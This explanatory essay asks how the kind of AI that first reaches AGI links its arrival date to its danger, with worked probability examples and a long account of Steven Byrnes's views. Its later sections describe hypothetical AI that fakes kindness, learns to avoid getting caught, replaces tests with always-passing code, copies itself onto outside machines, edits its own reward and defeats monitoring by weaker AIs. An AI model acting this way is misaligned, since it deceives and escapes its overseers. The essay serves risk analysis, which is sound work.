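# How the kind of AI that first reaches AGI links its arrival date to its danger

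## What it means for the kind of AI to link the date of AGI to its danger

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. People who study its risks mostly want to know when it will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Both answers may depend on which kind of AI gets there first, but people tend to treat the questions separately, as if the year of arrival had no bearing on the outcome.

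In its simplest form, the claim is that when AGI arrives affects how dangerous it is likely to be, because the date is a clue to what kind of AI it is. If AGI arrives within a few years, its builders will probably have reached it by scaling up and refining large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT and Claude, because no rival method is as far along. If it arrives only in 2050, LLMs will presumably have fallen short despite decades of funding and computing power, so some other method is more likely to have succeeded. LLMs pick up most of their abilities by predicting human writing. Another method might not, and might produce a machine with quite different aims. So someone who moves their expected date by twenty years may also, without noticing, have started worrying about a different kind of AI.

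### The terms

AGI has no settled definition, and the choice of one can move the date by years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who researches the safety of AI modelled on the brain, sets a high bar: a system that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human intervention. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI by its very large effects on the world, and gives killing everyone as the example, so the definition already includes part of the danger. A forecaster who adopts it may well report later dates and greater danger than her colleagues because of the definition, not the kind of AI involved. The plainer definition, based on the intellectual work a system can do, does not assume any particular outcome.

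A person's timelines are their probability distribution over the year AGI arrives. In June 2025, Byrnes gave his loosely as "probably 5 to 25 years", which puts most of the probability between 2030 and 2050 and some on either side.

A danger estimate is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent loss of human control, given that someone builds AGI. People often quote a figure called P(doom) without this condition, so a low number can mean that they think AGI would be safe or that they doubt anyone will build it in their lifetime.

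A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning and acting. Arguments about danger depend mainly on how these systems learn and where their goals come from.

### The candidates

An LLM starts out as a network that predicts text. Its developers feed it passages from a huge collection of human writing, have it guess each next word or word fragment, and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right guess more likely. In a companion post, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes finds it strange that once the network has learned that people write a certain word in a certain context, it also outputs that word in that context. Its predictions directly become its behaviour, without the network having to want to copy anybody. Learning to produce what humans produced in the same context is called imitation learning.

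Developers then fine-tune the network on examples of good answers, which is still imitation. Next they use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. They first reward the sort of answers that human raters prefer, and later reward success on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which is called RL on verifiable rewards. In 2016 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, compared machine learning to a cake. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the comparison to modern LLMs, in which learning from internet text is the bulk of the cake, fine-tuning is the icing and RL is the cherry on top. It adds that for LLMs that act as agents, RL may now take a larger share of the computing power than the comparison suggests.

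Byrnes thinks an LLM gets human-like desires and habits along with the human-like text. He gives an example in the discussion under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). A network trained only to predict text may well continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. If the same network is connected to tools, the likely continuation can become an action aimed at a goal people commonly have. One commenter there was not much reassured. He argued that even if nearly all the knowledge in an LLM comes from text, a comparatively small amount of RL could still reshape its goals, which are the part that matters for safety.

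*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes another way to gain skill, used by DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. Its predecessor AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to search through possible moves, but MuZero works without them. It turns the board or screen into an internal summary, then imagines sequences of actions and predicts which move would look best next, what immediate reward would follow, and how well things would go in the end. It searches through these sequences, acts, and uses the results to correct its predictions. In effect it can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero set a new standard on Atari video games and still played Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

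MuZero learns without copying human players. Its success is defined by a reward function, a piece of code that returns a number for a win or for points on the screen. Such code can fail to capture what its programmer intended. Byrnes recalls a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training produces an agent that pursues reward itself or one that keeps whatever habits happened to earn it. MuZero is nowhere near AGI, but it represents agents that learn mainly from reward and experience. An AGI of that type would have to manage in a world far messier than a board game.

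Brain-like AGI is Byrnes's term for a future AI that uses the human brain's learning methods. He classes it as a form of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" that nobody yet knows how to build. Such a system has a learned model of the world, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that uses that estimate to choose what to do. In terms of safety, he considers it more like MuZero than LLMs, though not exactly like either. It would not be a copy of anyone's brain, and it need not have human drives. He thinks the human reward function is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good.

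Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to. For example, someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. A brain-like AGI would learn a great deal from watching people or reading what they wrote, but it would have no built-in tendency to copy them. Its desires would come from whatever reward function its programmers gave it. It would also keep learning from its own experience, as a person does, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Byrnes expects such a system to be much more dangerous than today's LLMs, chiefly because it would not start with kindness imitated from humans.

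Two well-known critics of LLMs favour other designs. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) without being LLMs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks they will combine insights from deep learning with something else. LeCun's alternative centres on a world model, a network that learns from video and other sensory data to predict in outline what will happen next and what an action would change. A planner then looks for the actions that best meet objectives set by the designers. The goals are therefore specified explicitly, as they are for MuZero, even though LeCun wants to rely on RL as little as possible. Marcus favours neurosymbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols, rules and logic. This architecture doesn't determine where the goals come from,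 since engineers could write them as rules or let an LLM inside the system supply them.

### How new a new paradigm would be

The candidates overlap more than separate descriptions suggest. Alexander, a blogger who writes often on AI forecasts, treats "new paradigm" as a matter of degree and draws a family tree. Neural networks come in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in 2017. Chatbots trained on human ratings follow in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. One can then ask of any future AGI where it would branch off. A system that keeps the transformer and changes only the later training is a close cousin of today's models. LeCun's would branch off around 2010, after deep learning and before the transformer. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks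 at least, since the brain is one. (He draws the tree to argue that even a large step need not be far away.)

The tree shows how closely AI systems are related in technique, but systems with similar techniques may not be similarly dangerous. MuZero and LLMs both use deep neural networks, yet MuZero's behaviour comes from reward and an LLM's comes mostly from human text. Byrnes accepts that brain-like AGI would be a form of machine learning, but he objects to calling it "just" another form because he thinks the differences within that very large category determine how hard a system is to control. The tree doesn't settle whether he is right, but it does show that "a new paradigm" is too vague to support any conclusion about danger until someone says what has changed.

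Developers can also mix methods. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argued that basically all paradigms allow imitation alongside RL, and that developers might at first combine an early, weak version of a brain-like method with LLMs. Go programs, for example, played quite well with the help of imitation and human rules of thumb before AlphaZero learned the game from scratch. Developers have arguably begun to mix LLMs with symbolic AI too. A speaker at the World Science Festival said that most recent progress came from the "harness", the ordinary software that runs an LLM in loops and gives it tools such as a Python interpreter, and that this harness "is really symbolic AI". He meant this as a point against scaling and offered no measurement to support "most", but his description of how developers now build these systems is fair enough. An LLM with a harness is already a hybrid of sorts,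 though most people, including Byrnes, still call the whole thing an LLM.

### Prosaic AGI

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want it to pursue), named one kind of AGI "prosaic AGI". It is AGI built by adding data, computing power and engineering to known learning methods, without any fundamentally new idea about the nature of intelligence. Christiano was writing before the transformer existed, and he thought a superhuman prosaic AGI would most likely come from RL, though people now tend to take the term to mean LLMs. RL worried him because it can optimise a reward that is easy to compute, and he saw no ready way to make it carry out human wishes instead. The term therefore covers both a scaled-up LLM and a scaled-up MuZero, but not brain-like AGI, which needs discoveries that nobody has made.

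He wanted alignment researchers to study the prosaic case first, mostly because they could start at once. The methods were already known, so work on aligning them was nearly as feasible as it would be once the AGI existed. Some details remained unknown, but he put a limit on how much this could slow the work. Even if each possible design needed an entirely different solution, knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. If *p* is one quarter, the work would go at most four times as fast.

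He also put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%, which he thought was high enough given the size of the problem, and he expected that any other AGI would use many of the same techniques and raise some of the same difficulties. He guessed that alignment research matters perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, and he thought AI that arrives that early is much more likely to be prosaic. This is the near-date half of the claim that opened this section, and he made it years before ChatGPT. He used it to decide what to work on, and did not say whether an AGI built on new ideas would be more or less dangerous.

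Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that no argument for this view was nearly rigorous enough to justify confidence in it. He added that if the view were true, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to rely on coordination to keep anyone from building a prosaic AGI.

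### Two questions

The kind of AI links the date of AGI to its danger only if the date indicates the paradigm and the paradigm changes the danger. Suppose someone expects descendants of today's LLMs to reach AGI first, whether in 2029 or 2049. Even if she thinks brain-like AGI would be very dangerous, a later date gives her no reason to expect it, so her danger estimate shouldn't change. The date also shouldn't change the estimate of someone who is sure that an AGI of 2050 would be brain-like but thinks every AGI would be equally hard to control. Both conditions can hold to different degrees. If the date is a poor guide to the paradigm, even a large difference in danger between paradigms will shift the estimate only a little.

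The date of AGI can also affect its danger in other ways. Extra years give safety researchers more time, and they may make it easier or harder for governments to cooperate. These effects would exist even if only one kind of AGI were possible, so they aren't evidence that the kind of AI links the date to the danger, although they can add to such a link or cancel it.

There are three views on how the date of AGI affects its danger. The first is that a later AGI would be more dangerous, because the systems likely to arrive late would learn from reward and only a little from human examples. The second is that a later AGI would be safer, because the extra years, or the method that replaces LLMs, would make it easier to control. The third is that AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrives, because the danger comes from the capability itself, however it is built.

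## How to combine a date and a danger estimate that share a cause

Someone who has a danger estimate for each kind of AI can turn these into a danger estimate for each arrival date by taking an average. For a given date, she asks how likely each paradigm is to have got there first, multiplies that probability by the danger of that paradigm at that date, and adds up the results. In symbols:

P(D | t) = Σₖ P(k | t) × P(D | k, t)

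Here D is a catastrophe, t is the date AGI arrives, and k is the paradigm that reaches it first. The vertical bar means "given", and Σₖ means "add up over every paradigm". Statisticians call this kind of weighted average a mixture, so this is the mixture formula.

The kind of AI links the arrival date to the danger only if the weights P(k | t) change with the date and the dangers P(D | k, t) differ between paradigms. The danger within a paradigm can also depend on t, because other things may change over time, such as how much safety research people have done by then.

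### Independence

To get a joint estimate, a forecaster multiplies the probability of the date by the danger given that date:

P(t and D) = P(t) × P(D | t)

The probability that AGI arrives at date t and causes a catastrophe is always P(t) × P(D | t), where P(D | t) is the probability of catastrophe given arrival at t. Multiplying P(t) by P(D), the overall danger estimate averaged over all dates, is correct only if the date and the catastrophe are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probability of the other. Publishing one number for the date and another for the danger tends to encourage readers to multiply them this way.

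Two events can be correlated even though neither causes the other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated this with a touring theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to his example. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants, and on any night there is a 10% chance that the food is tainted. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling seriously ill after tainted food and a 10% chance otherwise, or 17% overall. The chance that both are ill on the same night is the sum of the chances for tainted and untainted food, 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is 7.3%. Multiplying 17% by 17% gives 2.9%, less than half the correct figure, because it treats the two illnesses as independent.

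Now suppose the manager already knows that the food was bad. The leading man's illness then gives her no further reason to expect the leading lady to be ill, because the food accounts for the whole connection between the two illnesses. Reichenbach said that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other, and statisticians call this conditional independence.

The date of AGI and a catastrophe could likewise be connected only through their shared cause, the paradigm. In that case, P(D | k, t) equals P(D | k). If we knew that the AGI of 2045 was a language model, we would learn nothing more about its danger from the year. The year helps us estimate the danger only when we don't know the paradigm, because it is a clue to which paradigm it was.

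### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone will eventually build AGI, and the first AGI has a 0.6 probability of being a language model and a 0.4 probability of coming from some new paradigm. The probability that it arrives by 2035 is 0.9 if it is a language model and 0.25 if it comes from the new paradigm. The danger is 10% for a language model and 40% for the new paradigm, whatever the arrival date.

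Out of 1,000 imagined futures in these proportions, language models reach AGI first in 600 (540 by 2035 and 60 later). The new paradigm reaches it first in the other 400 (100 by 2035 and 300 later). AGI therefore arrives by 2035 in 640 futures, or 64%.

Of those 640 early futures, 54 end in catastrophe with a language model (10% of 540) and 40 with the new paradigm (40% of 100). The danger given early arrival is therefore 94 out of 640, or 14.7%. Of the 360 late futures, 6 end in catastrophe with a language model and 120 with the new paradigm, so the danger given late arrival is 126 out of 360, or 35%. In total, 220 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe, so the overall danger estimate is 22%.

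The joint estimate for "AGI by 2035 and catastrophe" is 94 in 1,000, or 9.4%. A reader who had only the headline figures would multiply 64% by 22% and get 14.1%, which is too high by half. For the later period, the same shortcut gives 7.9%, but the correct figure is 12.6%. Her total would still be 22%, but she would put too much of the danger before 2035 and too little after it, which would mislead her if she were deciding how much safety work could wait until the 2040s.

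If the two dangers are swapped, so that language models carry 40% and the new paradigm 10%, the dates stay the same, but the danger becomes 35.3% if AGI comes early and 15% if it comes late, with 28% overall. The shortcut now underestimates the chance of an early catastrophe, giving 17.9% instead of 22.6%. So even if two people agree that late AGI would probably come from a new paradigm, one may find late arrival alarming and the other reassuring, because they disagree about which paradigm is more dangerous. More evidence about dates would not settle that disagreement.

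As long as each paradigm is equally dangerous at every date, one line gives both the direction and the size of the effect. Write L for language models and N for the new paradigm:

P(D | late) − P(D | early) = [P(N | late) − P(N | early)] × [P(D | N) − P(D | L)]

In the original example, the new paradigm accounts for 15.6% of early arrivals and 83.3% of late ones, a gap of 67.7 percentage points. The gap in danger between the two paradigms is 30 points. Multiplying the two gaps gives 20.3 points, which is the difference between the danger estimates for early arrivals (14.7%) and late ones (35%). This difference would be zero if either gap were zero.

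The first gap can also be small. Suppose the new paradigm, if it wins, arrives by 2035 with probability 0.8, nearly as quickly as language models. It then accounts for 37% of early arrivals and 57% of late ones. The danger is 21.2% for early arrivals and 27.1% for late ones, a difference of only about six points, even though the new paradigm is still four times as dangerous as language models. Date and danger are strongly linked only if the arrival date is good evidence of which paradigm won.

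Late arrival can be a sign of greater danger without causing it. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a falling barometer often comes before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so lowering the mercury by hand wouldn't bring on a storm. Likewise, suppose a government held back a language model that would have reached AGI in 2033 and let its developers finish in 2036. That future would move from the early group to the late one, but the system would still be a language model with a danger of 10%. Delay would raise the danger only if the new paradigm overtook language models in the meantime.

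### More than one common cause

The paradigm may well explain only part of the connection between date and danger, though we have so far assumed it explains all of it. If two events have a second common cause, they usually remain correlated even after we account for the first. For example, two actors who share meals and a cold dressing room will tend to fall ill together even on nights when the food was fine.

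Dividing the paradigms too coarsely causes the same problem. "A new paradigm" covers designs as different as brain-like AGI and a planner with hand-written objectives. Suppose the new paradigm in the example consists of two designs, each with a 20% chance of reaching AGI first. One has a danger of 20% and, if it is first, a 40% chance of arriving by 2035. The other has a danger of 60% and, if it is first, a 10% chance of arriving by then. The averages still match the original inputs, with a danger of 40% and a 25% chance of early arrival. But the safer design makes up most of the early arrivals, so the danger of "a new paradigm" is 28% if it comes early and 44% if it comes late. A forecaster who used 40% for both would underestimate the effect of the date. If the more dangerous design were the one more likely to arrive early, she would overestimate it.

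The second of the most debated common causes is preparation, meaning how researchers and governments use any extra years. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note on when to spend money and effort on AI risk, weighs this against the effect of the paradigm. The research group dates its scenarios by when AI can fully automate AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI, and focuses on the risk of AI takeover. It suggests that the "current paradigm might be unusually safe" because today's systems first learn from human text and so gain a deep understanding of human values. Short timelines make it especially likely that superintelligence will come from this paradigm, which is a reason to expect less takeover risk if AI arrives soon. Forethought still thinks it quite likely that the risk is lower on longer timelines, because it expects more resources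 and knowledge by then, and slower progress after AI research is automated, which would give institutions more time to react.

The example shows how much one has to assume to make such a judgement. Suppose the extra years halve the danger of a late language model, from 10% to 5%, and leave the danger of the new paradigm at 40%. The danger of late AGI then falls only from 35% to 34.2%, because one late AGI in six is a language model. Two decades of excellent work on language models would barely reduce the danger in 2050 if none of it carried over to the system that people built.

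Late AGI would be exactly as dangerous as early AGI, at 14.7%, if preparation cut the late danger of the new paradigm from 40% to about 16.6%, a reduction of nearly three fifths. A danger of 14.7% means about 53 catastrophes in the 360 late futures. Late language models account for 3 of them, which leaves about 50 for the 300 futures in which the new paradigm arrives late, or roughly 16.6%. If preparation cut the danger further, late AGI would be safer than early AGI.

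Halving the danger of both paradigms isn't enough to make late AGI as safe as early AGI. Late language models would then have a danger of 5%, a late new paradigm 20%, and late AGI as a whole 17.5%. Each kind of AI becomes safer with time, but AGI in general becomes more dangerous, because most early AGIs belong to the safer kind and most late ones to the more dangerous kind. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. So two people can both be right if one says that extra years make any given AGI safer and the other says that a late AGI is more worrying than an early one.

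| | AGI by 2035 | AGI after 2035 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| Chance that language models came first | 84.4% | 16.7% | 60% |
| Danger: language models 10%, new paradigm 40% | 14.7% | 35% | 22% |
| Danger: language models 40%, new paradigm 10% | 35.3% | 15% | 28% |
| Danger: 10% and 40% early, 5% and 20% late | 14.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

### Arrival as a race

The example assumed that language models would reach AGI early and a new paradigm would reach it late. We can examine this assumption by treating the arrival of AGI as a race between the paradigms. Each paradigm has a yearly rate, which is the probability that it reaches AGI in a given year if nobody has built AGI before then. We write h_L for the language models' rate and h_N for the new paradigm's, and ignore the chance that both reach AGI in the same year.

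Medical statisticians use this model for what they call competing risks, where a patient may die of cancer or of heart disease but only of whichever comes first. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, recommend thinking of it as a simulation in two steps. The sum of the rates determines when something happens, and then their relative size determines which thing it is. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that language models won is therefore

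h_L / (h_L + h_N)

with both rates taken at year t. One might expect the earlier years to matter too, because AGI can arrive in year t only if it failed to arrive in every year before. But this probability multiplies the chance of a language-model win in year t and the chance of any win in year t alike, so it cancels.

Suppose language models have a 12% chance of reaching AGI each year, other AI has a 3% chance, and these rates stay the same. AGI then has a 15% chance of arriving each year, and the chance that the first AGI is a language model is 12/15, or 80%. AGI also has an 80% chance of arriving within ten years (a coincidence) and a 4% chance of taking more than twenty. Even if it takes twenty-one years, the chance that it is a language model is still 80%. If the danger is 10% with language models and 40% with other AI, the danger estimate is therefore 16% for every arrival date.

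The arrival date is a clue to which paradigm won only if one paradigm's advantage grows or shrinks over time. Language models are four times as fast throughout this race, so they are the more likely winner at every date, and a late arrival doesn't count against them.

The rates can change as long as they change in proportion. If both fall by two thirds, to 4% and 1%, AGI will take longer, but language models will still get there first 80% of the time. Kochar and Proschan (1991), in *Independence of Time and Cause of Failure*, proved that the time of the first failure and its cause are independent if and only if the rates are proportional to each other. They had in mind machines with several components, any of which could fail first. For time measured in whole steps, such as years, Sreedevi, Sudheesh and Dewan (2021), in *A Non-Parametric Test for Independence of Time to Failure*, state the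 same condition and credit it to an earlier book by Crowder. If the ratio between h_L and h_N is constant, the date gives no information about the paradigm, so the kind of AI cannot link the date to the danger, however different the paradigms are.

The language models' rate might fall from 12% to 2%, perhaps because the easy gains have run out, while the new paradigm's stays at 3%. An AGI that arrives after the fall is a language model with probability 2/5, or 40%, and the danger estimate rises from 16% to 28%. The share would also be 40% if language models kept their 12% and the new paradigm's rate rose to 18%. AGI would arrive much sooner in this second case, but it would be just as likely to come from the new paradigm as in the first. The date can therefore become informative through either disappointing progress in language models or a breakthrough elsewhere.

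The 2035 example therefore assumed a large shift from language models to the new paradigm. Language models reached AGI first in 540 of its early futures and the new paradigm in 100, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. In the late futures, the counts were 60 and 300, a ratio of 1 to 5. To produce these counts, the ratio between the two rates, averaged over each period, has to change by a factor of 27. Someone who finds it obvious that late AGI would come from a new paradigm is assuming a reversal of roughly this size.

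The race model allows the paradigms to affect each other. Language models could help researchers invent their successor, or they could draw money and talent away from it. Kochar and Proschan explicitly allowed the components' lifetimes to depend on one another. The model uses each paradigm's rate in the actual world, where the other paradigm is present. A forecaster doesn't have to estimate when brain-like AGI would have arrived if nobody had ever built a language model, and that estimate could imply a quite different rate from the one she needs.

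The model can also be used to estimate the effect of a deliberate slowdown. A policy that cut both rates by the same proportion would delay AGI without changing the mix of paradigms, so any benefit would have to come from preparation. A policy that cut one rate proportionally more would change the mix, sometimes counterintuitively. Allignol and colleagues warn of a similar effect in medicine, where a treatment can lower the rates of two kinds of event and still make one of them a larger share of the events that occur. Suppose regulation halved the language models' rate from 12% to 6% and cut the new paradigm's from 3% to 1%. Whatever date AGI arrived, the chance that it came from language models would rise from 80% to 86%, even though their rate had halved.

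In medicine, researchers can check whether the ratio between two risks changes over time, because they have records of many deaths and their causes. Dykstra, Kochar and Robertson, in *Testing Whether One Risk Progresses Faster Than the Other*, took the ages at death of 99 male mice that had received a dose of radiation when young, and compared deaths from cancer with deaths from all other causes. The first four mice to die, all before day 63, died of something other than cancer. From day 700 on, cancer caused seven of the nine deaths. Their two tests rejected a constant ratio, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, in favour of one that shifts towards cancer with age, so a late death in this experiment was evidence that the cause was cancer.

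Even in medicine, such a test needs data on many deaths. When Dykstra and colleagues simulated samples of 25 with a ratio that rose slowly over time, the better of their two tests detected the change only 15% of the time, compared with 61% when the rise was steeper. AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody will ever have a sample from which to estimate how h_L / h_N changes. Forecasters have to argue for the ratio from how each paradigm is progressing, before either has reached AGI.

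## The view that a later kind of AI would be more dangerous

Steven Byrnes argues in detail that whatever replaces language models will be more dangerous than they are. He made the case in two posts in June 2025 and restated it in early 2026. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that brain-like AGI would appear suddenly and need little computing power. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that it would not care about people at all unless someone first invents a way to make it care. He expects AGI to turn almost at once into superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

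Byrnes's claim is about a kind of AI. He feels strongly that a later AGI would be better, other things being equal, because safety researchers have so much left to do, and he doesn't conclude that the world should hurry. His argument implies that a later AGI would be more dangerous only if we add the premise that an early AGI would probably be a language model and a late one probably wouldn't.

### What comes with imitation

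Almost all possible outputs are useless, so Byrnes argues that when an AI proves a theorem or runs a business well, something must explain how it found one of the few that work. For a language model, he thinks roughly 99% of the explanation is that people produce similar outputs in similar circumstances. For a brain-like AGI, roughly 99% would be that the output is a step in a plan, which the AI wants to carry out because of its past and present rewards. He allows that the figure for language models may fall if developers come to rely more on reward.

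Byrnes thinks language models are fairly safe because they acquire human habits along with this competence. In ordinary writing, a helpful person usually stays helpful when circumstances change, and rarely turns out to have been secretly plotting murder. A model that imitates such writing also reproduces this pattern. In 2025 Byrnes therefore agreed with most safety researchers that chatbots' good behavior probably did not conceal hidden motives.

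To show how a different sort of learner would see people, he describes a man called Ahmed in a queue. Someone watching Ahmed learns that he wants something at the front, that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody objects to his being there. She now knows she could queue too, and what would happen if she did. None of this makes her want to queue unless she already likes ice cream. Philosophers would say she has learned about what is, but not about what ought to be.

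Most real observers would feel more than that. They might pity Ahmed if he looked sad, or decide that only losers buy ice cream there. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social drives, which make people want to fit in and follow norms. A mind without these drives could still understand other minds, as a hunter understands the animal he is about to kill. Brain-like AGI would lack the drives unless its programmers put them in. It might learn from the internet exactly what people consider right and wrong, yet feel no urge to comply.

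Such an AGI would often behave well, because cooperating would usually benefit it. Some people expect that a system which gains from cooperating in 95% of situations will also cooperate in the remaining 5%. Byrnes thinks they are reading human social instincts into a machine that has none. He draws a comparison with psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others and, he says, only taught them to fake it better. He quotes Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes one man's sessions as an "empathy-faking finishing school". An anecdote from a popular book is weak evidence about people and even weaker evidence about software, but it illustrates his fear of a system that has learned all about kindness and uses it as a tool.

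If Byrnes is right, good behaviour in one paradigm is little evidence of good behaviour in the other. In an interview in early 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, told Byrnes that using Claude Code had made him slightly less worried, because it did long, valuable pieces of work and then stopped and waited for the next instruction. Byrnes didn't dispute the observation, but he expects more powerful AIs to have a quite different disposition because they will belong to a different paradigm. He says that if a future brain-like AGI seemed nice, one could be almost certain that it was pretending, unless someone had invented new alignment techniques by then.

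He has no such AGI to test this on, so in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), he appeals to the experience of people who built reward-driven agents and planning programs before language models took over. He says they found that these programs pursued their objective by any means available. Most of that experience comes from programs that played games or steered simulated robots and could not detect that anyone was watching. It is much stronger evidence for his claim that reward-driven systems exploit loopholes than for his claim that they would pretend to be kind for years.

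### Writing the reward function

Programmers could try to supply the missing drives. Byrnes expects the source code of a brain-like AGI to contain a slot for the reward function, and he thinks nobody knows what to put there. A language model usually interprets a plain English request sensibly, because it learned from human writing. The literal code of the reward function would shape a brain-like AGI instead. If its programmers rewarded it for writing software that passes automatic tests, it could earn the reward by writing good software or by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

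Language-model developers can avoid writing rewards by hand. They collect human judgements of good and bad answers, train a second network to imitate those judgements, and use its output as the reward. Byrnes argues against using the same kind of network in a brain-like AGI, because the method works for language models only when developers train lightly on the reward. Light training favours some of the model's existing behaviours over others, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting far from what it learned from text. With heavier training, the model produces nonsense that happens to score well, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over.

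A model that prints "bean" is harmless, but a brain-like learner would have no existing behaviour to choose from. Reward would have to build all its abilities from nothing, so weak optimisation would leave it "writhing around". With strong optimisation and a much better learning method than anyone has today, Byrnes expects an agent that exploits the flaw in its reward while remaining perfectly competent. He also thinks that a network of human judgements can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and that the AGI would learn the second.

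A well-chosen reward might still not be enough to make brain-like AGI safe. The AGI would judge its plans by its critic's estimate of future reward, and that estimate can be wrong about a plan nobody has tried. The actual reward would usually correct the estimate afterwards, but the correction would come too late if the plan was to copy itself onto an outside computer or edit its own reward function. The AGI would also keep learning while it worked, so new ideas could change its intentions even if they were good when its developers tested it.

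Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. The human brain learns from reward too, and most people are not ruthless, so a reward function that produces kindness must exist. He guesses that the human genome specifies compassion and norm-following in the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. Finding out what those lines do is a large part of his research. He is more hopeful here than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from AI for decades and often compares AI training to evolution. Evolution shaped people's drives, and the drives shaped their behaviour, so things could go wrong at either stage. Byrnes expects programmers to write the drives directly, which leaves only the second stage.

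His danger estimate for brain-like AGI therefore depends on how far research on its reward function has progressed. He calls the problem unsolved, and it may still be unsolved when someone builds the AGI. But if brain-like AGI is twenty years away, researchers have that long to work on the problem and study brains, so his argument gives less reason to fear brain-like AGI built in 2045 than brain-like AGI built today.

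### Why today's safeguards would lapse

People might still catch a dangerous AI in time, or keep it from doing much harm. Byrnes thinks current plans for doing so rely on features of language models that brain-like AGI would not have. His numbers here are guesses, and he mostly doesn't defend them in the posts.

Based on his opinions about what the brain computes, he guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it at human speed. Training would take a thousand times less computation than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this would be roughly 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then do it. Governments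 would be only slightly better off if they knew where every giant data centre was and what code it was running.

The guess could be far off. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter added that several newer network designs match the transformer but none does much better, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. On that view, there is no undiscovered method that needs far less computation. If Byrnes's figure is too low by a factor of ten thousand, training would take about ten times as much computation as GPT-4 did. Only well-funded organisations could then afford it, and monitoring data centres would be useful again, even if the AI's motives were as bad as he fears.

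He also guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate a brain-like system that looks irrelevant from a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, he says researchers and AIs put in millions of person-years over the same stretch. He again attributes the difference to imitation. Language models quickly reach something like human knowledge by copying it, but it is unclear how to take them further. A system that doesn't copy has to learn everything by itself, as AlphaZero did with Go, and if it can reach human level, he sees no particular reason it would stop there.

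Byrnes expects the next paradigm of AI to have little to show early on. In the interview with Shapira, he compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. A new heat tile for rockets does nothing to improve aeroplanes, so people who care only about aeroplanes will ignore it. He expects the next paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most. The exact speed matters less for the danger than the fact that developers would have few chances to study a weak version. He doubts that they would even release a product before the superintelligence existed.

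Many safety researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AIs to check stronger, untrusted ones. Byrnes thinks language models are trustworthy enough to do this but not capable enough, while a weak brain-like AI would be no more trustworthy than a strong one. Even a trustworthy supervisor might become untrustworthy, because it would have to learn the stronger system's new ideas to follow its work, and those ideas might change the supervisor's aims too. Spot checks would also be hard. After an AGI had spent six months building a start-up, each of its decisions would depend on everything it had learned about the business, and a supervisor without that knowledge would have to redo most of the work to judge one decision.

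He is equally doubtful about asking brain-like AIs to help with alignment research. He thinks any such AI good enough to help would find it much easier to invent superintelligence, which by then would take only a little more tinkering. Humans would have to do the alignment research beforehand, while the new paradigm still looked like a curiosity.

### Whether the new paradigm could imitate too

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Byrnes that basically any paradigm can combine imitation with reward. The brain may do little imitation, but Greenblatt expects that a modified version of its algorithm would perform better after another 10²⁶ operations of imitating the best available data, about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. Developers would have a strong reason to try this, because it would give them useful results sooner.

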